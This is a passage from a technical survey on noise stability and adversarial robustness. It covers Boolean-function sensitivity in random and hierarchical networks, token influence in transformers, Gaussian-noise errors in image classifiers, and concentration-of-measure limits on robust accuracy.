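Jonasson and colleagues also show that, for a fixed input, about half of the strings exactly k flips away receive the other answer if the network is deep enough and its output rule reverses when all of its inputs do. They leave open what an adversary who knows the weights can do, but for these networks the case k = 1 implies that flipping a single bit changes the answer on almost any input, and that about half of the bits would work. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) reports a milder result for random networks of ReLU neurons,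 which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise. In these networks, the nearest input with a different label is on average at most of order √n/log n flips away, compared with about 0.40√n for majority.

Training makes weights depend on one another. Jonasson and colleagues use a simplified model of this, in which the weights on all the connections leaving a neuron have the same pairwise correlation r. When r is very close to 1, all the neurons in a layer compute nearly the same function, so small differences between inputs usually disappear and the network is stable. With weaker correlation and enough layers, the network is sensitive to small differences. The proof of stability requires 1 − r to be below log log n/(18 log n), and the proof of sensitivity requires it to be above 4(log log n)³/log n. The second threshold exceeds 1 until n reaches about 10⁷⁰⁰, so the proof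 of sensitivity covers no correlated network of practical size.

### Convolutions and hierarchies

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, and all the neurons in a layer use the same weights. Jonasson and colleagues consider networks in which every neuron outputs the majority of a three-bit window. They show that as the number of layers grows, the function is noise-stable if neighbouring windows start one bit apart (a stride of 1) but noise-sensitive if they start two bits apart (a stride of 2).

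At stride 1, two equal neighbours stay equal in every later layer, and the output is the value of the equal pair nearest the centre of the input. That pair includes the central bit three times out of four. It follows that the central bit has an influence of 0.6 and that a 1% flip rate changes the output at most 3.6% of the time. This is below the 6.4% floor for functions with low influences, which is possible because the network is close to a dictator. An adversary can always change the output with at most two flips.

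At stride 3, the windows no longer overlap, and the network computes a majority of majorities of majorities. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, treat such trees in general. They assume independent inputs, branches that share no inputs, and components that are not close to linear. If at least a share s of each component's variance lies outside its linear part, one level of the tree turns a correlation ρ into at most

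(1 − s)ρ + sρ².

Repeating this makes the final correlation shrink exponentially with the number of levels, after a first stretch whose length grows like log(1/(1 − ρ)).

In a tree of majorities of three, each level changes the correlation between the clean and noisy values from ρ to exactly ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. At a flip rate of 1%, a tree of eight levels on 6,561 bits changes its answer 17% of the time, and one of ten levels on 59,049 bits does so 26% of the time. These functions are balanced and each bit has very little influence, yet they are much less stable than majority. A network that meets all the theorem's conditions may therefore change its answer far more often than the 6.4% floor.

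The result can fail when components output more than two values. Li and Mossel construct a tree in which every component outputs one of four values, encoding both a majority and an unchanged copy of the first input bit. Every component is far from linear, but the copied bit passes through all the levels, so the output stays correlated with its noisy version at any depth. They also prove a version with a stronger condition on the components that rules out such copying. Real networks also reuse the same inputs in many branches, which neither version allows.

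Instability also makes these functions hard to learn. Li and Mossel show that a standard form of noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network does little better than guessing on a deep balanced hierarchy, unless the network's size or the number of training steps grows with the depth. A function learned through training may therefore be more stable than a deep random one.

### Influence in trained language models

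Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured influence in trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, which are all small by today's standards, on sequences of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They defined a token's influence as the average size of the output's gradient with respect to the vector that represents the token.

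In each model, about 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. No more than ten could, since the shares add up to one, but even five such tokens account for at least half of the total. The first and last positions had the most influence, and every token had some.

This suggests that the low-influence condition fails for these models, but that is an inference, because the theorem's influence counts changes in a yes/no answer, while a gradient measures the response to a tiny change in a vector. If the theorem's influence follows the same pattern, the √ε floor doesn't apply, and the models may be more stable under random token changes than any function with evenly spread influence.

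The same pattern would help an adversary who can change only a few tokens, as it does with a dictator. Haris and colleagues did not test attacks, however, and the tokens with the most influence on average need not be the best ones to replace in a particular text. The adversary may also be unable to change some positions. RoBERTa, for example, normally adds fixed markers at both ends of its input.

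### From stability to simple polynomials

Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a measure of how simple a network is. They prove that a stable function has little weight on high-degree terms, which takes only a few lines. Scale the function so that its squared coefficients add up to 1, and let R be the share on terms of degree T or more. Noise multiplies that share by at most ρ^T and the rest by at most 1, so

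noise stability ≤ (1 − R) + ρ^T · R, and therefore R ≤ (1 − noise stability)/(1 − ρ^T).

If the stability is at least 1 − δ, then R is at most δ/(1 − ρ^T). To guarantee that R is no larger than some η above δ, it is enough that

T ≥ log(1 − δ/η) / log ρ.

Both logarithms are negative, so the threshold is positive. The lemma in the paper's main text has log(1 − δ/η)/log(1/ρ) instead, which is negative. That would allow T = 0 and imply that a function's entire weight is less than itself. The appendix has the correct sign.

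Majority has stability 0.713 at ρ = 0.9, so the bound limits the weight on terms of degree 15 or more to at most 36%. The true share is about 14%. The usual alternative bound is the sum of all influences divided by T. For majority on 1,001 bits with T = 15, it gives 25/15, which is greater than 1 and so doesn't limit the share.

For trained models, Haris and colleagues compare the two bounds on the weight at degree 15 and above. They label the figures as percentages of the total weight:

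| Bound based on | GPT-2 | BERT | Gemma | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise stability | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0157 | 0.02 |
| Total influence | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.19 |

The stability bound is tighter for all four. However, the lemma assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussians, and the vectors of a real text don't meet that condition.

Low degree also doesn't mean that few inputs matter. Majority has 64% of its weight on single bits but depends equally on all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence*, which gives a similar lemma for bits, warns that a function with little high-degree weight need not be geometrically simple. Only the influence measurements show that a few tokens dominate.

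### Can training change a network's stability?

Haris and colleagues also trained small transformers with an extra term in the training objective that rewards similar outputs on an input and a noisy copy of it, with some tokens replaced by random ones. On addition modulo 113, the model trained with this term generalized after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. In a small language-modelling test with a vocabulary of 500, it reached 70% accuracy within 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. Its noise stability stayed high, while the noise stability of the model trained without the term fell.

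Without the extra term, a network's stability tends to approach that of the rule it is learning, because a network that computes an unstable rule correctly must itself be unstable. A transformer learning the parity of a few bits started out very stable, and its stability then fell towards ρ^k, the stability of parity on k bits. Its stability began to fall before its error on new data did.

Noise in the training data can prevent this. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on uniformly random bit strings with some bits randomly flipped, but took the labels from the clean strings. The best guess from a noisy string x is the sign of the smoothed function T_ρ f(x), which can differ from f(x). For example, the earlier rule outputs −1 only if all three bits are −1. At a flip rate p, the probability that a noisy string of three −1s was also three −1s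 before the noise is (1 − p)³. Once p exceeds 20.6%, this probability is less than half, and the best guess is +1 for every string.

Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions, because smoothing never changes their sign. Transformers learned both functions from noisy inputs when the rule involved only a few of the bits. On odd majorities, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network.

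Peters and colleagues show that the best guess of a random n-bit function's output from a noisy input is simpler than the function itself. Flipping a given bit changes the function's output half the time, but changes the best guess only about 24% of the time when the noise rate is 30%. In experiments with 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed to recover the original function.

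To separate the effect of the noise from the transformers' preference for simple functions, Peters and colleagues built a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much simpler function. The transformers learned the simpler function, and found the target only when the researchers added a penalty for simple solutions and kept its strength within a narrow range. The effect depends on fairly high flip rates, and the researchers tested only independent flips of uniform bits. In that setting, training on noise can make a classifier's predictions more stable while making them wrong on clean inputs.

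## Image classifiers in Gaussian noise

Tests on photographs usually add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value (scaled from 0 to 1) and assume that the true label stays the same. The classifier makes an error if its label for the noisy image differs from the clean image's true label, as under the corrupted-instance criterion.

### From an error rate to a distance

Take an image that a linear classifier labels correctly, at distance r from its flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so that part is σ times a single standard Gaussian, however many pixels there are. It exceeds r with probability

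μ = Φ(−r/σ), which gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here μ is the error rate in noise, Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number of dimensions n affects only the length of the noise, which is about σ√n.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, typical noise has length 0.17, less than that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 by 32 colour image, it has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error.

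Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error away only slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Stronger noise is a more demanding test, but Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Changes smaller than that are almost invisible in the larger photographs they used.

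### How flat does the boundary have to be?

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the √n ratio between random and adversarial changes for linear classifiers. They measured robustness to noise by the radius of the largest sphere around an image on which at most a given share of points gets a different label. For a share of 1% and large n, their bounds put this radius between 0.31√n and 0.69√n times the distance to the boundary. The half-space relation gives 0.43√n.

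They also trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s. For images of 784 pixels, the half-space relation predicts a ratio of 12. The measured ratio was about 12 for a linear machine, 11 for one with a quadratic boundary, and 10 for one with a cubic boundary.

A classifier can be accurate and still have its boundary very close to the data. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the vertical ones are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by brightness. With four pixels and a brightness difference of 0.1 per pixel, a brightness change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation instead, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71.

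*Robustness of classifiers*, by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, considers a semi-random case in which the adversary can change an input only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. A unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection of length only about √(m/n) onto this subspace, so the adversary needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted adversary does. If m is 1% of n, this factor is only about 10.

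Curvature matters because these longer changes reach parts of the boundary that may have bent away from its tangent plane. At distance L, a boundary with radius of curvature R has bent by about L²/2R. For L = r√(n/m), this is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rn/2m. The paper's theorem for curved boundaries has a condition of this form. For an adversary limited to 1% of a large image's dimensions, it requires R to be at least roughly 500r.

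Fawzi and co-authors tested the √(n/m) formula on four real networks, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for two of them. For subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, the average length of the shortest successful change was within 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, the adversary could add only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and still changed the label without visibly altering the picture.

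*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reverses the procedure by drawing random directions within subspaces that attacks have found. The distances to the boundary vary more when these subspaces have more dimensions. A flat boundary would also produce this pattern.

### A bound for every classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell published in 1975, needs no assumption about the boundary. Let E be any set of errors, and let μ be the probability that noise around a given image lands in E. For every distance t,

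P(the noisy image is within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Half-spaces attain equality, and they are also the optimal sets in Borell's theorem on noise stability. Harper's theorem leads to the same formula for random bits, with 2r/√n in place of t/σ when the adversary can flip r bits.

At a 1% error rate, this gives the earlier median bound of 2.33σ, and with σ = 0.1, at least 99% of the noisy images are within 0.47 of an error. The inequality holds for any classifier in any number of dimensions, but it bounds the distance to an error from a noisy image, not from the clean one.

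The clean image lies at the centre of the noise, far from a typical noisy version, and the two can be at very different distances from the nearest error. Suppose that a classifier of 3,072-dimensional images is right within a distance of 5.71 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1 it errs on about 1% of noisy versions. The median noisy version is 0.17 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 away. Conversely, noise could miss a tiny pocket of errors only 0.01 from the clean image. The half-space relation therefore has to be tested on the clean images of real networks.

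### Nearby errors in trained networks

Ford and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They tested an ordinary network and a noise-trained one on each collection. On CIFAR-10 they also tested an adversarially trained network, which had learned from images altered by an attack. To train the noise-trained networks, they added noise to each training image, drawing a new noise strength σ between 0 and 0.4 each time.

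For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy versions. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss while staying within a set distance of the image. The half-space relation predicts that the nearest error is 2.33σ away, and for most test images the measured distance was close to this. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

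Individual images can deviate much more from the flat-boundary prediction. With noise at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet photograph of a panda was classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which would put an error at distance 0.246 if the boundary were flat. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the same noise would cross it 38% of the time.

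Ford and colleagues also used PGD to measure the distance from the noisy images themselves to the nearest error. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. A network may therefore not be able to move its errors much farther from noisy images unless it makes fewer errors in noise. But PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter and further below the maximum.

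One network for handwritten digits was an exception. Adversarial training had made it robust to small changes in every pixel, apparently because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 it was right 78% of the time, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, which blackens random pixels, it was right 28% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. Robustness to small adversarial changes does not guarantee robustness to noise if the boundary is far from flat.

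### Two thousand random changes per image

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) emphasize that random noise rarely causes the errors that an attack causes easily. They trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moved along it until the label changed, up to a length of 5. This worked on about 90% of test images on average, and the average length of a successful attack ranged from 0.35 to 1.47 across the pairs.

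They then applied 2,000 random changes to each image that the attack had fooled, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. In so many dimensions, nearly all points in a ball are close to its surface, so almost every change had close to the full length. The table shows how many of these test images changed label at least once in 2,000 attempts:

| Length of random changes | Same as attack | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
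|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with the fewest failures | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Pair with the most failures | 0.3% | 1.5% | 16.6% | 58.8% |

Each ImageNet image has 150,528 values. Random changes ten times as long as the attack fooled one standard network at least once on only 1.4% of images, and another on only 2.5%.

The apparent conflict between these results and those of Ford and colleagues arises because they concern noise of different lengths. If the nearest error is at distance r, noise of length 10r has σ = 10r/√n, and the half-space relation gives an error rate of Φ(−√n/10). For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one failure in about 67 million noisy copies of an image. To reach the 1% error rate that Ford and colleagues used, noise has to be about 24r long for CIFAR-10 and 167r for ImageNet.

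If the true error rates were 10⁻⁸, however, 2,000 attempts would almost never have produced a failure, yet up to 59% of images had at least one. This is probably because the attack follows a single direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. For example, the attack fooled the network on a photograph of a cat with a change of length 1.94. Random changes ten times as long fooled it 83 times in 2,000, which suggests an error at a distance of about 0.61. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the attack's length was 0.39, and four random failures suggest an error at about 0.20. A more thorough search might find these closer errors, although a curved boundary could also explain the random failures.

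A classifier can fail rarely under random noise even when its region of errors is large. The error region of a linear classifier fills half of the space, but noise of limited length misses it because only a tiny part of each random change points towards the boundary. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) argues that adversarial changes must be a small subset of all possible changes, because otherwise a few samples of noise would find them. This is true only of changes of limited length.

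### Does more dimension hide the errors?

Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary at distance r, a random change from a ball of radius L crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − r²/L²)^(n/2).

This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, but only if L stays fixed, which means the noise in each pixel gets weaker. If σ stays fixed instead, L grows like σ√n and the bound approaches ½e^(−r²/2σ²), which does not depend on n, so adding pixels does not make errors harder to find.

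Their "two-ball" model describes how a classifier can be accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack at once. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 2c apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them. The points need not be uniform, but their density is at most A times the uniform density. The balls overlap when c is below 1, but almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore at a distance of about c from the boundary, on the correct side. Sutton and colleagues prove that:

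- the classifier errs on at most ½A(1 − c²)^(n/2) of points;
- an attack of length L succeeds on at least 1 − ½A(1 − (L − c)²)^(n/2) of points, for L between c and 1 + c;
- a random change from a ball of radius L, applied to a random point, causes an error with probability at most A(1 − c²/(1 + L)²)^(n/2);
- with probability at least (1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))², every change that pushes one random point more than γ past the boundary also fools another random point of the same class.

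They also show that the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary, so the attack is easy to compute.

For uniform balls with c = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the classifier errs on at most one point in ten million, and an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but one in ten million. The bound for random changes of length 1 is 2.1%, but the actual rate is about 0.004%. A change that pushes one point 0.2 past the boundary also makes the classifier mislabel nearly all the other points in that class.

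Stability in noise depends on how far typical points are from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two half-balls whose flat faces touch. Many points then lie very close to the boundary, and the failure rate no longer goes to zero as the dimension grows. For random changes of length L up to 1, the rate approaches arctan(L)/π, which is 3.2% at L = 0.1. This resembles majority on random bits, where noise changes the answer mainly in near-ties.

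(Sutton and colleagues generalize the two-ball results to arbitrary distributions and to boundaries that are moderately warped planes. Their guarantees then depend on how far the boundary strays from the plane and how steeply it slopes.)

### Does training on noise protect against attacks?

By the half-space relation, a network that makes fewer errors in noise should also have its nearest errors farther away. Ford and colleagues found that noise training increases this distance, but adversarial training increases it more. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance.

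Sutton and colleagues found little protection. They retrained the networks for nine of their class pairs with random changes of a fixed maximum length. Averaged over the nine pairs, the results on test images were:

| Noise length in training | Approximate σ | Accuracy | Images the attack fooled | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
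| 16 | 0.29 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

The last two columns include only images that the network classified correctly, and the attack lengths include only those on which the attack succeeded. As accuracy falls, images near the boundary drop out of the comparison, so Sutton and colleagues warn that even the slight increase in attack length at the strongest noise may not be a real improvement.

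Training on weak noise may have shortened the attacks without moving errors closer. The random failures suggest that the single-direction attack overestimated distances for the original networks. If training on noise makes the gradient point more directly toward the nearest error, the attack's measured length falls even if that error has moved farther away. Ford and colleagues used a stronger attack and larger networks, so their finding of a moderate improvement is probably more reliable.

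Training with noise can also miss errors that the noise rarely reaches. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, with fresh noise each time. Errors that noise reaches less than once in 200 draws may never appear in training. If the decision boundary is flat, these are the errors more than 2.6σ from the image, or 0.26 when σ = 0.1. The network may still learn something about them from other images, but adversarial training searches for them directly.

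Errors on noisy images are hard to eliminate, even by training on the same kind of noise. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The benefits of training on noise can also fail to extend to other distortions. On images with severely altered contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 86% accurate, while one trained on noise up to σ = 0.4 was 18% accurate. A noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after the same images were JPEG-compressed.

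Measuring accuracy in noise can still provide a simple check on a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they kept standard attacks from finding the remaining errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Recent tests

Newer defences often keep adding noise when the network is in use. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and added noise to an inner layer in both training and testing. Against a strong version of PGD with strength 0.10, networks with equal, independent noise in every neuron had 26% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 54% when the noise had the same total variance but followed the pattern in which attacks disturb that layer. Ordinary Gaussian noise on the input, at σ = 0.45, worked about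 as well as this structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but less well against strong ones.

Preble and colleagues also derived the pattern from the layer's response to images with Gaussian noise, without using attacks. This gave 69% accuracy instead of 72% against a weak attack, and 33% instead of 25% against a strong one. In these networks, random input noise therefore disturbs the layer in much the same directions as attacks do. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

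Attacks on a randomized network should average over its noise, because a gradient from a single draw can point in a poor direction and make the network look more robust than it is. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports a test with this averaging on a defence that uses Gaussian noise and also removes suspected adversarial changes from images. Adding the noise raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 65.3% to 67.5% when every pixel value could change by up to 8/255, and from 81.0% to 84.4% for changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5.

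*DIGN* (2026) reports a much larger gain from a noise-based method for adapting networks that are already robust. The method reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which is 29 percentage points more than a network of the same width with a common form of adversarial training. Because the method starts from robust networks, the result does not show what noise training achieves alone.

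Other researchers treat robustness to random changes as a goal in its own right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most changes within a given distance instead of all of them, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. *PRBench* (2025) introduces the first benchmark for comparing such methods with adversarial training.

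Training a classifier to resist random changes can leave it less robust to adversarial ones. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), a method designed for random changes resisted them better than six established methods did on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its advantage grew with the size of the changes, but its accuracy under PGD and another strong attack was slightly lower than that of standard adversarial training.

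## Data on which every classifier is fragile, and whether images are like that

The limits for uniform bits and for Gaussian noise both come from concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds a fixed share of the points lies close to almost all the others, even if that share is as small as an accurate classifier's error rate. How well this explains attacks on photographs depends on whether photographs are spread out over such a space.

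### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, in a uniformly random direction from the origin and at a distance of either 1 or 1.3. Points are labelled by their distance, so a rule that computes the distance classifies every point correctly.

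*Adversarial Spheres* trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no errors on 20 million new points. A projected gradient descent attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The attack moved the point back onto its sphere after every step so that its true label could not change. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

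The sphere's geometry explains how errors can be rare yet close to the average point. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to its equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33/√n above the equator. By an isoperimetric inequality, a cap is at least as far from the average point as any other error region of the same size. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about z/√n, where z is again the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. In 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million.

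Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task and found that their errors were nearly as far away as the bound allows. The errors of such networks can be much farther away only if there are far fewer of them.

A classifier can avoid all errors on this data. One network squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. It met this condition when trained on unlimited data. After training on a million examples, it made no errors in 20 million tests, even though well over half of its coefficients were out of range. A typical input mixes all 500 coefficients, so the wrong ones average out, but an attacker can move the input towards the directions where they are worst. Even a network that started out perfect acquired errors within 1,000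 further training steps, because training lowers the average loss and can do so while the worst case gets worse.

### Theorems for general data

To extend this to other data, let κ(r) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than r away from a set containing half of all inputs. The data are concentrated if κ(r) falls quickly as r grows.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a general result of this kind in 2018 for the error-region criterion. Suppose the error region contains a share of inputs larger than κ(s). Then at least half of all inputs lie within s of an error. Otherwise, more than half would lie farther than s from the error region, which is impossible for a region larger than κ(s). It follows that all but a share κ(r) of inputs lie within s + r of an error. The result covers every classifier with a non-negligible error rate on any sufficiently concentrated distribution,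 but it does not apply to a perfect classifier. Elvis Dohmatob extended it in 2019 to study the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial accuracy.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. Their inputs are images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, so they fill an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Each class has a probability density that never exceeds some bound U. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance r of an image with a different predicted label, with probability at least

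1 − U · e^(−πr²)/(2πr).

(The exponent here corrects a misprint in the published theorem.) The proof carries the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality over to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniform point in the cube, and because the slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), this map multiplies distances by at most 1/√(2π).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are within distance 1 of a point that the classifier assigns to another class, however many pixels the images have. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart.

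The theorem covers perfect classifiers because it counts a change of label as a success even when the new label is correct.

The bound is also very sensitive to U. Suppose a class is uniform over images of 3,072 values in which every value is below 0.99. Its density is then about 2.6 × 10¹³. At r = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value, the bound is far below zero, so it no longer shows that the class is fragile, although the class may still be.

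For ℓ∞ changes, the guarantee is weak even when the data are uniform. With a budget of 8/255, a set that fills half the cube is guaranteed to grow only to about 53% of it. A classifier that checks whether a single pixel is brighter than one half comes close to this limit. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every pixel at once, which defeats rules that add up many pixels but helps little against a rule that reads only one. This single-pixel rule is a dictator, which is the worst balanced function against chosen bit flips but close to the best against ℓ∞ changes.

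Dohmatob (2020) also derives lower limits on error under attack that hold for every classifier. These limits depend on the shapes of the class distributions rather than on ordinary test error. He proves similar limits for inputs corrupted by random noise.

### Measuring concentration in real images

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate its concentration from samples. They fix an error rate, such as 5%, and search for a region that contains 5% of the images and that an adversary can reach from as few other images as possible. If 6% of the images are in the best region or close enough for the adversary to reach it, concentration alone would not rule out a classifier with 94% robust accuracy.

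The search can miss the best region, so the true limit may be higher than the estimate. In 2019 Mahloujifar and co-authors searched among regions built from rectangular boxes and estimated a limit of about 82% for CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead. These are the best regions for some Gaussian distributions, and the ℓp distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula. Their method uses half of the images to look for directions in which images vary a lot relative to how far the adversary can push them, then measures the chosen half-space on the remaining images.

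On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known to be 26.0%, the half-space method gave 26.4% and the older one 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, the shares of images in or within reach of an error region that holds roughly 5% of them were:

| Largest change to any pixel value | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (2019) | 8.1% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 28.8% |
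| Half-spaces (2021) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

For perturbations of up to 8/255, concentration permits a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, close to the 95% maximum for a classifier with 5% error. If images were Gaussian along the chosen direction, the largest allowed perturbation would move an image by only about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with a full standard deviation in the artificial data. Much of this difference is probably because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, which makes images vary far more along some directions than they would if their pixels were independent.

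This is strong evidence that concentration does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be fragile, but it does not show that a learning algorithm could find a classifier whose errors all fall in the chosen half-space.

### Which errors would a real classifier make?

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the method ignores labels. In a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, for example, the error region hardest for an adversary to reach lies on the far side of one cluster, where any sensible classifier is right. Actual errors tend to occur between the clusters, where they are easier to reach.

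To account for this, they used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is the share of people who rejected the official label plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% say "cat", the official label, and 35% say "dog", the label uncertainty is 0.75. It averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassify.

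Zhang and Evans therefore searched only among error regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, their estimate of the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82%. (This matches the 2019 figure by coincidence.) The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy.

They describe the 82% as a maximum, but they found it with the same kind of search that produced the earlier estimates, so a better search could raise it. They also built their regions from boxes, which had proved very inefficient on CIFAR-10 without the label condition.

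Networks have since closed much of the gap. One published in 2023 has 71.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. DIGN, the 2026 method for adapting robust networks, reached 76.1% under AutoAttack, which is usually run with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This is nearly 18 points below the limit from concentration alone, but about 6 below the estimate that takes labels into account.

Ambiguous images account for only part of the remaining errors. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network give no answer on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. No choice of 2% could have raised it above 60.7%.

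### When a robust classifier can exist

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues also implies that if some classifier, such as a person, recognises a class after every change of length r, then the images in that class can fill only a tiny part of the cube. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this into a general condition that almost all of a class's probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They call this condition concentration, but later work calls it "localisation", which is clearer because the condition is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure.

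Their proof that robustness requires localisation is short. Scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. Let F be the region that the classifier assigns to a class, and let S be the part of F that no change of length r can leave. Adding a ball of radius r around every point of S gives a set that still fits inside F. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of that set's volume is at least the sum of the n-th roots of the volumes of S and the small ball. Since F is no larger than the unit ball, it follows that

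volume of S ≤ (1 − r)ⁿ · volume of F ≤ e^(−nr) · volume of F.

Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels that keep their label under every change of ℓ2 length 0.5 make up at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the region with that label.

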